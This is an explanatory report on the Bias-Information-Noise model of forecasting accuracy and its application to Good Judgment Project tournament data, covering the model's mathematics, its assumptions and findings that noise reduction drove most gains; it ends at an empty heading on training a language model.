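# The Bias-Information-Noise (BIN) model of forecasting accuracy

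## The forecasting tournament and the three sources of error

The Bias-Information-Noise (BIN) model is a statistical method for explaining why some probability forecasts are more accurate than others. It divides forecasting performance into three parts: bias, a systematic tendency to put probabilities too high or too low; information, valid knowledge about the outcome; and noise, random scatter unrelated to the outcome. Forecasters can improve on any of these, and an accuracy score alone does not show which one they improved.

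*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) applied the model to data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a series of forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community. The project's experiments indicated that its three methods for making forecasters more accurate all worked, but did not show how. The researchers had designed the methods mainly to remove biases and help forecasters use more knowledge, and had explained the gains in those terms, but the BIN analysis attributed the largest share to a reduction in noise. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who ran the project and co-wrote the paper, were therefore revising their own explanation.

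### The tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the forecasting programme from 2011 to 2015. According to IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation*, the goal was to make intelligence forecasts more accurate, precise and timely by finding better ways to elicit, weight and combine many people's judgments. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the programme consisted of four tournaments and supported five university teams, and that the Good Judgment Project alone studied over a million forecasts on more than 500 events.

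One question was whether the European Union would grant Serbia candidate status by 31 December 2011. Forecasting began on 1 September and stayed open for four months, and the answer was no. Forecasters entered a probability and could revise it whenever they changed their minds. Other questions concerned German and Spanish bond yields, the Syrian civil war, Arctic sea ice and Ebola. IARPA chose varied topics so that it could measure general forecasting skill, with as little help as possible from specialist knowledge of particular countries or people.

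The forecasters were volunteers and were not representative of the public. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that they were recruited through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth, and had to have a bachelor's degree and complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. Of those who qualified, 83% were men and almost two thirds had some postgraduate education. They received $150 for the first year if they answered enough questions, regardless of accuracy, and competed on leader boards.

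The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. Someone who gave Serbia a 10% chance scored 0.1² = 0.01 on that question; had Serbia become a candidate, the same forecast would have scored 0.9² = 0.81. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The squaring makes confident mistakes expensive, and it also makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. Saying so gives an expected score of 0.21, while rounding up to 100% gives 0.30. (The project's own early papers used the original form of the score, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and for "no". On a yes/no question that doubles every number, so the scale runs from 0 to 2.)

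The project won by a wide margin. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, cites margins over the official control group of 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, which he takes to mean that the project's Brier scores were lower by those percentages. These figures are for the project's combined forecasts, and part of the improvement came from the statistical algorithms used to merge individual answers. The BIN analysis examines the individual forecasts before they were combined.

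### Training, teaming and tracking

Training, which the project intended to reduce bias, was a roughly 45-minute tutorial in probabilistic reasoning at the start of the forecasting year. It taught people to begin with a reference class (a set of comparable past cases) and to average estimates when several were available. It also taught them to watch for overconfidence, confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and base-rate neglect (ignoring how often events of a given class happen).

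Teaming put forecasters into groups of up to 25 people in the first year and up to 15 in the second. Members shared news and reasons on a website and criticised one another's forecasts. This might not have helped, because people who work alone make largely separate errors, which tend to cancel when their answers are averaged, whereas teams can herd, loaf or fall into groupthink. The project therefore gave teams extra instruction in keeping high standards of evidence and criticising constructively, to help them pool knowledge that individuals would otherwise keep to themselves, without the usual pressure to agree.

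Tracking is named after the school practice of teaching children of similar ability together. At the end of each year, the project designated the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and offered them places in elite teams for the next year. The first group had 60 people in five teams of twelve. The project wanted to see whether the forecasters with the most insight into the evidence would do even better working together.

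Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to training and to teams, so any initial differences between the groups should be due to chance. Superforecasters, however, earned their places through their first-year success, so comparing them with ordinary teams mixes the effect of picking good forecasters with the effect of putting them together. If that success had been luck, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year, but Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this. Kokotajlo describes some falling back, with roughly 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next. Either way, skill clearly played a large part, but it is harder to say how much the elite teams added to it.

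For second-year forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the period a question was open, untrained individuals averaged a Brier score of 0.39 on the 0-to-2 scale and trained individuals 0.36. Untrained teams averaged 0.32, trained teams 0.28 and superforecasters 0.19.

Some researchers doubt that training and teams caused the gains attributed to them. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and when, so someone who picked easy questions, or waited until the answer was nearly known, would look skilled. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, reanalysed the tournament's first two years with a model that estimates each person's ability separately from these choices. In their analysis, the effects of teaming and training on ability shrank, largely vanished or in some cases reversed. Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration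 on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, replies that knowing which questions to take on and when to answer is part of being a good forecaster. She proposes a joint experiment in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period.

The original analysis partly addressed this problem by standardising scores within each question, and the benefits of training and teams remained after adjustment for the date of a person's first forecast and the number of updates. The BIN analysis reduces the problem further by comparing the two groups on the same questions, using forecasts as they stood thirty days before each question resolved. But individuals still chose which of those questions to answer, and a standing forecast could be weeks old. The experiment Mellers proposes seems worth running to test whether the two interventions improve ability in the narrower sense.

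### Why the scores could not settle the route

Mellers and colleagues had already decomposed the Brier score in 2014, using an older method that separates calibration from resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events (do things given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time?), and resolution is how well forecasts distinguish events that happen from events that do not. Training, teaming and tracking improved both, but the improvements could not be traced to a particular source of error, because noise harms both measures. A forecaster who reacts to irrelevant news gives extreme probabilities too often and also distinguishes events less well. Better calibration could therefore mean less bias or less noise, and better resolution could mean more knowledge or less noise.

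Distinguishing bias from noise takes many forecasts. Nate Silver, the election forecaster, gave Hillary Clinton a 70% chance of winning the US presidency in 2016. She lost, but nobody can tell from that one result whether 70% was a sound estimate, a biased one or a noisy one. Over many questions, a biased forecaster keeps erring in the same direction, so the average forecast differs from the base rate. A noisy forecaster is too high on some questions and too low on others, for reasons unrelated to the outcomes.

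INSEAD Knowledge's *The Secret Ingredients of Superforecasting* explains the distinction in terms of signals. Information comes from meaningful signals, noise comes from irrelevant ones, and bias comes from organising information in the wrong way. On the Serbian question, a forecaster might have had information from following the accession talks, bias from thinking that diplomatic breakthroughs are more common than they are, and noise from a rumour that had no bearing on the decision. Noise can also come from forecasters themselves, because memory is unreliable and people may turn the same vague hunch into 60% one day and 75% another. Satopää and colleagues count all of these causes as noise without trying to separate them.

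### Two tosses of a coin

In each round of the paper's own, simpler illustration, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability that both tosses land heads. The four possible results are equally likely, so the base rate is 0.25. The paper gives averages and variances for several forecasters but no Brier scores, so the scores below were calculated for this report.

Someone who knows nothing about the tosses should forecast a 0.25 probability of two heads every time. One round in four ends in two heads, giving a squared error of 0.75² = 0.5625. The other three each give 0.25² = 0.0625, so the average is 0.1875.

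If the forecaster sees the first toss and it is tails, two heads are impossible and the right forecast is 0, which has a squared error of 0. If it is heads, the right forecast is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens next. The average squared error falls to 0.125. The forecasts now vary from round to round because the forecaster has partial information, knowing the first toss but not the second. This variation isn't noise because it follows the outcome, and the average forecast is still 0.25, so it adds no bias.

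To illustrate bias, suppose the forecaster sees the first toss but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. The forecast after tails is still 0. The forecast after heads is 0.6, which scores 0.16 if the second toss is heads and 0.36 if it is tails, for an average of 0.26. Over all rounds the score is 0.13, slightly worse than the 0.125 without the bias, and the average forecast rises from 0.25 to 0.30.

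To illustrate noise, the researcher reports two results, but only one belongs to the pair that counts. The other comes from an unrelated toss, which the forecaster mistakes for the second toss of the pair. The forecaster says 1 after hearing "heads, heads" and 0 after hearing anything else. The two real tosses and the unrelated one have eight equally likely combinations. The forecast is exactly right in six of them. In the other two, the forecaster says 1 when the real second toss was tails, or 0 when both real tosses were heads. Each of these mistakes scores 1, so the average score is 2/8 = 0.25. This forecaster has real knowledge and no bias (the average forecast is still 0.25), yet does worse than someone who knows nothing about the tosses and always forecasts 0.25.

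A forecaster who sees neither real toss can make the same two errors. A biased one always says 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A noisy one says 0 or 0.5, depending on an unrelated toss that the forecaster mistakes for the first.

| Brier score | No bias or noise | Believes heads is 60% likely | Relies on an unrelated toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees neither real toss | 0.1875 | 0.1996 | 0.25 |
| Sees the first toss | 0.125 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

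In the last column, seeing the first toss makes no difference to the score, partly because the better-informed forecaster also reacts more strongly to the irrelevant toss, raising the forecast as far as 1. The example doesn't prove that noise is worse than bias in general, since the sizes of the errors are arbitrary. A forecaster who saw the first toss but thought the coin landed heads 90% of the time would score 0.205, which is also worse than the score of a forecaster who knows nothing.

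A little algebra shows how the parts combine. The variance of the forecasts measures how much they move around their own average, and their covariance with the outcome measures how far they move with it. In the coin example Satopää and colleagues count the covariance as information and the rest of the variance as noise. For an unbiased forecaster the Brier score is then

0.1875 − information + noise,

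where 0.1875 is the variance of the outcome itself. Seeing the first toss is worth 0.0625, which gives 0.125. The forecaster misled by the unrelated toss has the same 0.0625 of information, but forecasts with a variance of 0.1875, which leaves 0.125 of noise and brings the score to 0.25.

The same calculation is slightly off for the biased forecaster who sees the first toss. Those forecasts have a variance of 0.09 and a covariance of 0.075 with the outcome, so the difference of 0.015 would count as noise, even though this forecaster relied on no irrelevant signal. Bias and noise get mixed up on a scale that stops at 0 and 1, so the BIN model measures them on a scale without limits.

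## How the model separates bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues start from an imaginary universe of signals. It contains every past or future fact that makes an event more or less likely, along with irrelevant facts. The event happens if the sum of the relevant signals, called Z*, is greater than zero. Nobody can observe Z*, but the outcome shows whether it was positive.

Across events, Z* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of μ* and a variance of 1. The base rate is Φ(μ*), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below μ*. A mean of 0 gives a base rate of 50%, and a mean of −0.81 gives 21%.

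A forecaster picks up some of the signals, relevant and irrelevant, and combines them into an interpretation, Z. The three components describe how Z relates to Z*:

- Bias is μ = E[Z] − E[Z*], the gap between their averages. With a base rate of 21%, a forecaster who knew nothing about individual events and had a bias of 0.5 would always say 38%.
- Information is γ = Cov(Z, Z*), the extent to which the two move together. It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 would mean omniscience. Real forecasters fall short partly because some of the signals still lie in the future.
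- Noise is δ = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*), the variation left over. It has no upper limit. According to the guide to the BINtools software on CRAN, an archive of packages for the R programming language, a value of 1 means that forecasters use as many irrelevant signals as there are relevant ones in the universe.

The formula for noise is the one from the coin example, applied to interpretations instead of probabilities. It builds on a result in *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) that the variance of a perfectly calibrated forecaster's predictions equals their covariance with the outcome. In that framework, forecasters disagree only because they have different information. The BIN model also allows for bias and noise.

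The forecaster reports a probability, which the model calculates as

p = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ)).

A forecaster who trusts Z treats it as the best estimate of Z*. The signals the forecaster has not seen have a variance of 1 − γ, so the forecast is Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)). With information γ of 0.36 and an interpretation Z of 0.8, the forecast is Φ(0.8/0.8) = Φ(1), or 84%. Adding a bias of 0.4 to Z would raise the forecast to 93%, and adding 0.8 from an irrelevant signal instead would raise it to 98%.

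### Why the model uses the probit scale

Interpretations lie on the probit scale, which has no limits. On that scale, bias shifts only the average and noise widens only the spread. Converting interpretations to probabilities mixes these effects. Suppose noise moves the 84% forecaster up or down by one probit unit with equal chance. The forecast is then 98% or 50%, which averages 74%, so symmetric noise looks like a downward bias. Bias also limits how much noise can spread the probabilities, because forecasts that average 95% have little room to rise.

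Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 become infinite on the probit scale, so Satopää and colleagues replaced them with 0.0001 and 0.9999. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) used 0.01 and 0.99 in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a follow-up on methods of combining forecasts. The first pair lies 3.7 units from the middle of the scale and the second 2.3, so the choice could affect the estimated noise of people who often forecast 0 or 1.

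### Why forecasters must be unaware of their errors

Suppose the base rate is 50% and the forecaster with information of 0.36 also has noise of 0.36. An interpretation of 0.8 still leads to a forecast of 84%, because the forecaster treats all of it as knowledge. But half of the variation in the interpretations is noise, so events that get this forecast happen only 67% of the time.

A forecaster who knew about the noise would say 67% instead. However much data we had, we could not distinguish these corrected forecasts from those of someone with no noise and information of γ²/(γ + δ) = 0.18. Similarly, a forecaster who knew the size of their bias would subtract it, and their forecasts would then be indistinguishable from those of an unbiased forecaster.

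Satopää and colleagues therefore assume that forecasters are unaware of both errors and believe that μ and δ are zero. They argue that the Brier score rewards people for removing any error they know about, so any remaining error is probably unknown to them. This seems reasonable, but it means that the model measures the errors left in the stated forecast after any self-correction. If the forecaster above learned to say 67%, the estimated noise would fall from 0.36 to zero and the estimated information would halve, even though they would be reading the news exactly as before. This makes it hard to tell whether a fall in estimated noise reflects anything more than reduced overconfidence.

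If forecasters are unaware of their errors, the model can separate bias (μ), information (γ) and noise (δ). Suppose half of the events happened and the forecasts, converted to probits, have an average of 0.25, a variance of 1.125 and a covariance of 0.45 with Z*. According to the model, the covariance equals γ/√(1 − γ), so γ is 0.36. The variance equals (γ + δ)/(1 − γ), so δ is also 0.36. The average equals (μ* + μ)/√(1 − γ), and μ* is 0 because half of the events happened, so μ is 0.2.

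Z* is hidden, so in practice the covariance has to be estimated from how much higher the forecasts were for events that happened than for events that did not. The estimate requires many events of both kinds.

### Estimation and its checks

Satopää and colleagues fit the model to two groups of forecasters at once so that they can estimate the probability that one group is less noisy than the other. The model has ten unknowns: the mean of Z*, three components for each group, and three covariances that describe how alike forecasters' interpretations are within and between the groups. Their Bayesian method starts by treating all possible values as equally likely, then uses the data to draw 2,000 plausible combinations of values. If the trained group is less noisy in 1,900 of them, the posterior probability of lower noise is 95%. A reported probability of 1.00 means that the comparison held in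 all or nearly all of the combinations.

The researchers tested the method on simulated forecasts with known components. One simulation had a base rate of 21% and 75 forecasters per group, with control-group values similar to those of the project's untrained individuals. As the number of questions rose from 10 to 200, the estimates approached the true values. The real comparisons used between 87 and 191 questions. In another 1,000 simulated data sets with 100 questions each, the typical error was always below 0.14 and mostly well below 0.05.

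The worked example on CRAN, with 300 events and 100 forecasters per group, also recovers all three components closely. Its estimate of the covariance between forecasters in the treated group is less accurate, at 0.15 compared with a true value of 0.20. This is only one run, but the covariances matter for determining how much of an error forecasters share.

Satopää and colleagues rely on three further assumptions.

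The model treats the hidden variables as normally distributed. This keeps the mathematics manageable, and it is plausible if people combine many independent signals and no single one dominates. It seems less plausible when a single leak settles the question. When the researchers simulated data with more extreme values than a normal distribution produces, the method still recovered bias, information and noise reasonably well.

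The model treats members of a group as interchangeable. Their forecasts can differ, but they have the same expected bias, information and noise. This lets the researchers use questions that different people answered, but the results describe only the group's average. If some members habitually gave high probabilities and others low ones, the model would probably count much of the difference as noise, even though each person's error was systematic. Estimating everyone separately is difficult because the overlaps in knowledge must be logically possible. For example, two people who each know more than half of everything relevant must have some knowledge in common.

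**Events are independent.** In the model, every question has the same base rate and the same expected bias, information and noise. Once these are known, the forecasts and outcome of one question don't help predict those of another. To make the questions comparable, the researchers kept only yes/no questions that were open for at most 180 days. They reworded them so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, which makes bias a matter of expecting too much or too little change.

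To test for independence, the researchers checked whether people who gave higher probabilities on one question also did so on another. Across more than 1,200 pairs of questions in each experimental condition, the average correlation was 0.12. Simulations with dependent outcomes suggested that the method could tolerate 97% of the correlations they found. This is reassuring, but it tests the forecasts rather than the outcomes. A correlation of 0.12 could arise because some people habitually give high or low probabilities, and a low correlation would not rule out a common cause behind several events. The researchers warn that one process can drive many outcomes in macroeconomic questions, and questions about AI progress may have the same problem.

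Simulations show that the method works when the data come from the model or something close to it, but they can't show that real forecasters resemble the model. In a discussion of Commoncog's *Reduce Noise, Not Cognitive Biases*, one reader objected that the researchers assume their model is correct and then use it to deduce something they cannot measure. Another wanted them to derive a prediction from the model and verify it by experiment.

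Satopää and colleagues had run a pilot experiment of roughly this kind. People predicted the moves of computer programs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. The control group saw a limited record of earlier rounds, and the other groups saw altered versions:

- For more information, people saw about twice as many rounds.
- For more noise, the researchers randomly changed three defections to cooperation or three acts of cooperation to defection.
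- For more bias, they made errors in one direction only, turning cooperation into defection.

The model's posterior probabilities reflected each of these changes. Because the researchers manipulated what real people saw, this is better evidence than any simulation could give that the components measure bias, information and noise. It does not establish that the estimated sizes of the components are right.

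The researchers also tested simpler versions of the model on tournament questions they had not used for estimation. Removing bias or noise from the model made the fit worse. Assuming that all members of a group had the same information made little difference, even though the 2015 framework treated differences in information as the main reason for disagreement.

Because noise is the leftover category, whatever the model gets wrong may still be counted as noise. If the model described trained forecasters better than untrained ones, training would appear to reduce noise. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that similar results across several interventions make it unlikely.

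### Dividing a difference in Brier score

The three components and the base rate determine a group's expected Brier score, so the model can predict how the score would change if one component changed. However, the size of that change depends on the other components. Noise reduces accuracy more when a forecaster acts on it confidently, and information improves accuracy less when there is a lot of noise.

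The paper illustrates the effect on the division with an extreme example in which the base rate is 50% and neither group has any bias. The control group has no information and infinite noise, so its forecasts jump between 0 and 1 at random and its expected Brier score is 0.5. The treatment group has complete information and no noise, so its score is 0.

| Order of changes | Score at each step | Credit to noise | Credit to information |
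|---|---|---|---|
| Remove noise, then add information | 0.5 → 0.25 → 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Add information, then remove noise | 0.5 → 0.5 → 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average of the two | | 3/8 | 1/8 |

Removing the noise first leaves an uninformed forecaster who predicts 50% every time and scores 0.25. But giving the noisy forecaster complete information first doesn't improve the score, because the noise is still infinite. The data give no reason to prefer either order, so Satopää and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings, which averages each component's contribution over all possible orders. Three components can be ordered in six ways, but bias doesn't change in this example, so only the order of noise and information matters.

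Shapley values have the advantage of adding up to the whole improvement. But the 3/8 depends partly on the averaging rule, and it does not measure the practical effect of removing only the noise.

At a base rate of 50%, the forecaster with information and noise of 0.36 has an expected Brier score of 0.239. Removing the noise alone would lower it to 0.191, a 20% improvement. But noise accounts for 46% of the gap between this forecaster and a perfect one, because half of the orders make the forecaster omniscient before they remove the noise. The formula then turns every forecast into 0 or 1, and with forecasts that extreme, the remaining noise greatly raises the Brier score.

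The same caution applies to the paper's "maximum achievable" contributions, which compare real groups with perfect forecasters. The order should matter much less when two groups of people differ only slightly.

The shares also add up to the difference the BIN model predicts, which may not match the observed difference. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, used the BIN model to compare trained language models with an untrained one. Measured as percentages of the untrained model's Brier score, the predicted and observed improvements differed by roughly one to two percentage points.

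### Noise as disagreement

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise differently, as unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. In one example, underwriters at an insurance company set premiums for the same five fictitious customers, and the premiums differed by a median of 55%. Measuring this variation doesn't require knowing the right premium, whereas BIN noise is defined by its relation to outcomes.

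A comparison of forecasters' judgments can show either more or less noise than the BIN model does. Suppose two forecasters each know 36% of everything relevant to a question, with no overlap and no noise. They will often disagree, but the model attributes all of the disagreement to information. Now suppose that everyone in a group reads the same newspaper and believes the same irrelevant stories. They may agree perfectly, in which case comparing their judgments would show no noise, but the BIN model would show a lot because their shared errors are unrelated to the outcomes.

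In the BIN model, interpretations of the same event have a within-group variance of γ + δ − ρ, where ρ is the covariance between two forecasters' interpretations. This variance is close to what Kahneman and his co-authors would measure as noise. If the group shares all its signals, ρ equals γ + δ and the disagreement disappears, however large δ is. According to the guide on CRAN, ρ can reflect shared information as well as shared noise, so it does not show how much of the noise is common to the group. That would be useful to know, because averaging forecasts cancels individual noise but not shared noise.

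### Comparison with calibration and resolution

The older division of the Brier score, which Allan Murphy published in 1973, uses only forecasts and outcomes. It sorts forecasts into bins, such as all those near 70%, and gives

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the forecasts in a bin and how often the events in that bin happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and is 0.25 when the base rate is 50%.

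A derivation in *Foresight Arena* (2026) shows that this decomposition is exact if all forecasts in a bin are identical. Otherwise, binning introduces an error, and the parts may not add up to the score, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out. Even so, Murphy's method needs no hidden variables or assumptions about what forecasters know of themselves.

But noise harms both calibration and resolution, and the BIN model's formulas show by how much for the forecaster with information of 0.36:

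| Forecaster | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.191 | 0 | 0.059 |
| Noise of 0.36, unaware of it | 0.239 | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| Noise of 0.36, corrects for it | 0.221 | 0 | 0.029 |

Noise makes the score worse by 0.048, of which 0.018 is miscalibration and 0.030 is lost resolution. Bias also causes miscalibration, but Satopää and colleagues show that it moves the points up or down on a plot of how often events happened against the stated probabilities, while noise rotates the points. The BIN model uses that difference to separate the two errors.

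Satopää and colleagues claim two other advantages: their method can divide scores other than the Brier score, and it provides measures of uncertainty, which they say existing methods lack. The claim about existing methods seems too strong, since *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* had already shown how to estimate the variance of Murphy's components.

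## What produced the gains in people and in a language model

In their main results, Satopää and colleagues compare pairs of groups 30 days before the questions resolved. About 19% of the questions ended in a change from the status quo.

The first three columns of figures show the model's estimate of how much each component reduced the control group's Brier score. The last column shows noise's share of the total reduction.

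| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Noise's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Training teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 82% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 45% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 51% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% | 50% |

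Noise reduction was the largest source of improvement in every comparison. It accounted for nearly all of the gain from training individuals, but only about half of the superforecasters' advantage and slightly less than half of the gain when trained people joined teams.

In the BIN estimates, training reduced individuals' noise from 0.91 to 0.70. Their bias barely changed (0.46 to 0.45), even though *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) called the training a debiasing module. Their information stayed at 0.34, and the posterior probability that training increased it was only 0.52. The overall size of the gain is consistent with the 2016 paper's direct measurements, which showed that the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%.

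Teaming changed all three components. When trained people joined teams, bias fell from 0.42 to 0.31, information rose from 0.31 to 0.45, and noise fell from 0.77 to 0.54. Teaming was the only intervention with strong evidence that it reduced bias. The posterior probability of a reduction was 0.99 for untrained people and 1.00 for trained people.

Superforecasters had more information than trained teams (0.60 against 0.44) and much less noise (0.28 against 0.65). The evidence that they were less biased is weak, with a posterior probability of 0.73, even though a 10% cut is attributed to bias in the table. The bias estimates are 0.22 for the trained teams and −0.09 for the superforecasters, so the superforecasters clearly gave lower probabilities of change. But with only 140 questions, the base rate is uncertain, somewhere between 13% and 28%, so it is hard to tell which group's average was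 closer to it.

The published components imply that untrained individuals gave changes a 38% chance on average, twice the base rate. They also imply that superforecasters gave changes a 21% chance on average, against a base rate of 20% on their questions.

The actual Brier scores also suggest how much these errors reduced accuracy. Someone who knew the base rate in advance and forecast 19% every time would have scored about 0.15. Untrained individuals scored 0.21 and trained individuals 0.19, both worse than the constant forecast. Trained teams scored 0.14, slightly better than the constant forecast, and superforecasters scored 0.08. Nobody could have known the exact base rate beforehand, but a rough guess would have been enough to beat most individuals.

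Satopää and colleagues conclude that eliminating noise would cut the control group's Brier score by roughly 50%, and eliminating bias by roughly 25%. These are Shapley values for a move to perfect forecasting, so they partly reflect the effect of removing noise or bias from forecasters who already have perfect information. Removing only the noise from untrained individuals' forecasts would lower the model's predicted score by about 38%, and removing only the bias would lower it by about 20%. Noise still matters about twice as much as bias, but 50% is too high an estimate of what noise reduction alone could achieve.

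The researchers suggest several reasons for the fall in noise, none of which they tested separately. Training may have helped people turn vague hunches into consistent numbers, for example by showing them that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% only 9 to 1. Team members could see one another's forecasts and risked losing status over a wild one. Noisy forecasters would have been unlikely to qualify as superforecasters, so some of that group's lower noise comes from selection.

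Bias may be harder to reduce because doing so requires a good estimate of the base rate. Forecasters had to find one for subjects as different as United Nations arms embargoes and the Nikkei stock index, which takes skill and effort.

### The last sixty days

Satopää and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the 60 days before resolution. The differences between groups shrank as resolution approached. Lower noise remained the main reason trained teams beat untrained ones, and its effect was larger between 60 and 30 days out than in the final month. Throughout the 60 days, it also accounted for almost half of trained teams' advantage over trained individuals.

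The other half of the teams' advantage came more from lower bias early on and more from better information as the deadline approached. News accumulates over that time, and team members seem to have made better use of it than people working alone. Superforecasters showed a similar pattern. Sixty days before the deadline, they had less noise and bias than trained teams but not much more information, and their lead in information appeared later.

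About ten days before questions resolved, superforecasters briefly became more biased than trained teams, a reversal that Satopää and colleagues call a "bias bump". The superforecasters' average forecast had fallen below the base rate. The researchers suspect that some superforecasters, hoping to finish first, were forecasting 0% with a week left in which the event could still happen.

Suppose a superforecaster believes that an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5%. The event doesn't happen 19 times out of 20, and this slightly improves their Brier score in those cases, from 0.0025 to 0.000025. When the event does happen, their score worsens from 0.90 to 0.99. Reporting 5% is therefore slightly better on average (0.0475 against 0.0495), but someone who cares only about coming first may prefer to report 0.5%.

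This explanation is plausible, but the supporting evidence is thin. Of the events that superforecasters gave an average probability below 5% five days before resolution, 1% happened, compared with none for trained teams. The comparison included only 140 questions, so 1% is about one event, and a frequency of 1% isn't too high for forecasts below 5%. Satopää and colleagues also say they cannot be sure of the motive.

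Unjustified certainty also occurred among forecasters who were not superforecasters, and before the last few days of a question. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, examined 494,552 forecasts from three years of the same project. Nearly 8% of them expressed complete certainty, and these were right only 84% of the time, whereas forecasts made with 95% confidence were right 90% of the time. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of a question's life, compared with about 90% in the last fifth, and attributed this to a failure to update.

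Tetlock and Mellers had emphasised superforecasters' ability to pick up subtle clues that others missed. The 2021 paper attributes their better scores more to suppressing random error, and suggests that discipline may matter more than creativity. But superforecasters were also much better informed, with an information estimate of 0.60 compared with 0.32 for untrained individuals on the same questions.

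### Less noise or less confidence?

Overconfident forecasts are closer to 0 or 1 than the forecaster's knowledge justifies. The BIN model counts this as noise, not bias. A group could appear less noisy by moving its forecasts towards the middle, without interpreting the evidence any better. The training included a specific warning against overconfidence, so it might have done little more than make forecasts less extreme.

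The paper doesn't test this, but the published estimates are enough to do so. If untrained individuals had pulled every forecast a fifth of the way towards their group's average on the probit scale, their estimated noise would have fallen from 0.91 to about 0.59, a larger drop than training produced. Their estimated information would also have fallen, from 0.34 to 0.28.

But the correlation between their interpretations and Z*, the hidden variable that decides the outcome, would have stayed at 0.30. This correlation equals γ/√(γ + δ), and shading cannot change it because shading shrinks all the interpretations by the same proportion. If an intervention raised the correlation, people's forecasts followed events more closely. The standard deviation of the forecasts on the probit scale shows whether people also became more cautious.

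| Comparison | Spread of forecasts | Correlation with Z* |
|---|---|---|
| Training individuals | 1.38 → 1.26 | 0.30 → 0.33 |
| Training teams | 1.24 → 1.15 | 0.28 → 0.38 |
| Putting trained people in teams | 1.25 → 1.34 | 0.30 → 0.45 |
| Trained teams → superforecasters | 1.40 → 1.48 | 0.42 → 0.64 |
| Untrained individuals → superforecasters | 1.40 → 1.48 | 0.28 → 0.64 |

The objection is strong for individuals. Training narrowed the spread of their forecasts by 9% and raised the correlation only slightly. Narrowing the spread of untrained individuals' forecasts by 9%, with no other change, would have produced about 60% of the improvement that the model attributes to training.

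Moore and colleagues found a similar result without the BIN model. They compared forecasters' confidence in the outcome they considered most likely with how often that outcome happened. Training reduced individuals' overconfidence from 4.3 to 2.0 percentage points. Most of the reduction came from a drop in average confidence, from 64.9% to 63.5%, while the share of correct forecasts rose only from 60.7% to 61.5%.

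But training probably did more than make people cautious. It also improved resolution in the 2014 analysis, and making every forecast less extreme by the same proportion cannot improve resolution, because the forecasts stay in the same order. The rise in correlation from 0.28 to 0.38 among teams is also too large to dismiss easily.

Shading cannot explain any of the effects of teaming and tracking. Forecasts in trained teams were slightly more spread out than those of trained individuals, and superforecasters' forecasts were more spread out still. This casts doubt on Satopää and colleagues' suggestion that team members became less noisy by making more cautious forecasts. Moore and colleagues also found that untrained team members were slightly more confident than untrained individuals (65.8% against 64.9%) and were right more often (62.9% against 60.7%).

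The superforecasters' correlation was 0.64, much higher than the 0.28 for untrained individuals. Either knowing more or reacting less to irrelevant news would raise the correlation, so the correlation alone is not enough to tell which made them more skilled. To divide the improvement between information and noise, the BIN model relies on its assumption that forecasters are unaware of their errors.

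The noise estimate may also include some model error, since Satopää and colleagues' results show signs of a poor fit. The published components imply Brier scores of about 0.20 for trained teams and 0.13 for superforecasters, but both groups were more accurate than that, with actual scores of 0.14 and 0.08.

One possible cause is the treatment of forecasts of exactly 0%. On the probit scale they become −3.7, which greatly increases the variance even when the forecast was right. Because the normal curve is symmetrical, the model would predict more mistaken high forecasts than people made. If this inflated the noise of both groups equally, the difference between them might still be about right, but nobody has checked. The ranking of noise above bias and information seems more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

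### Training a language model

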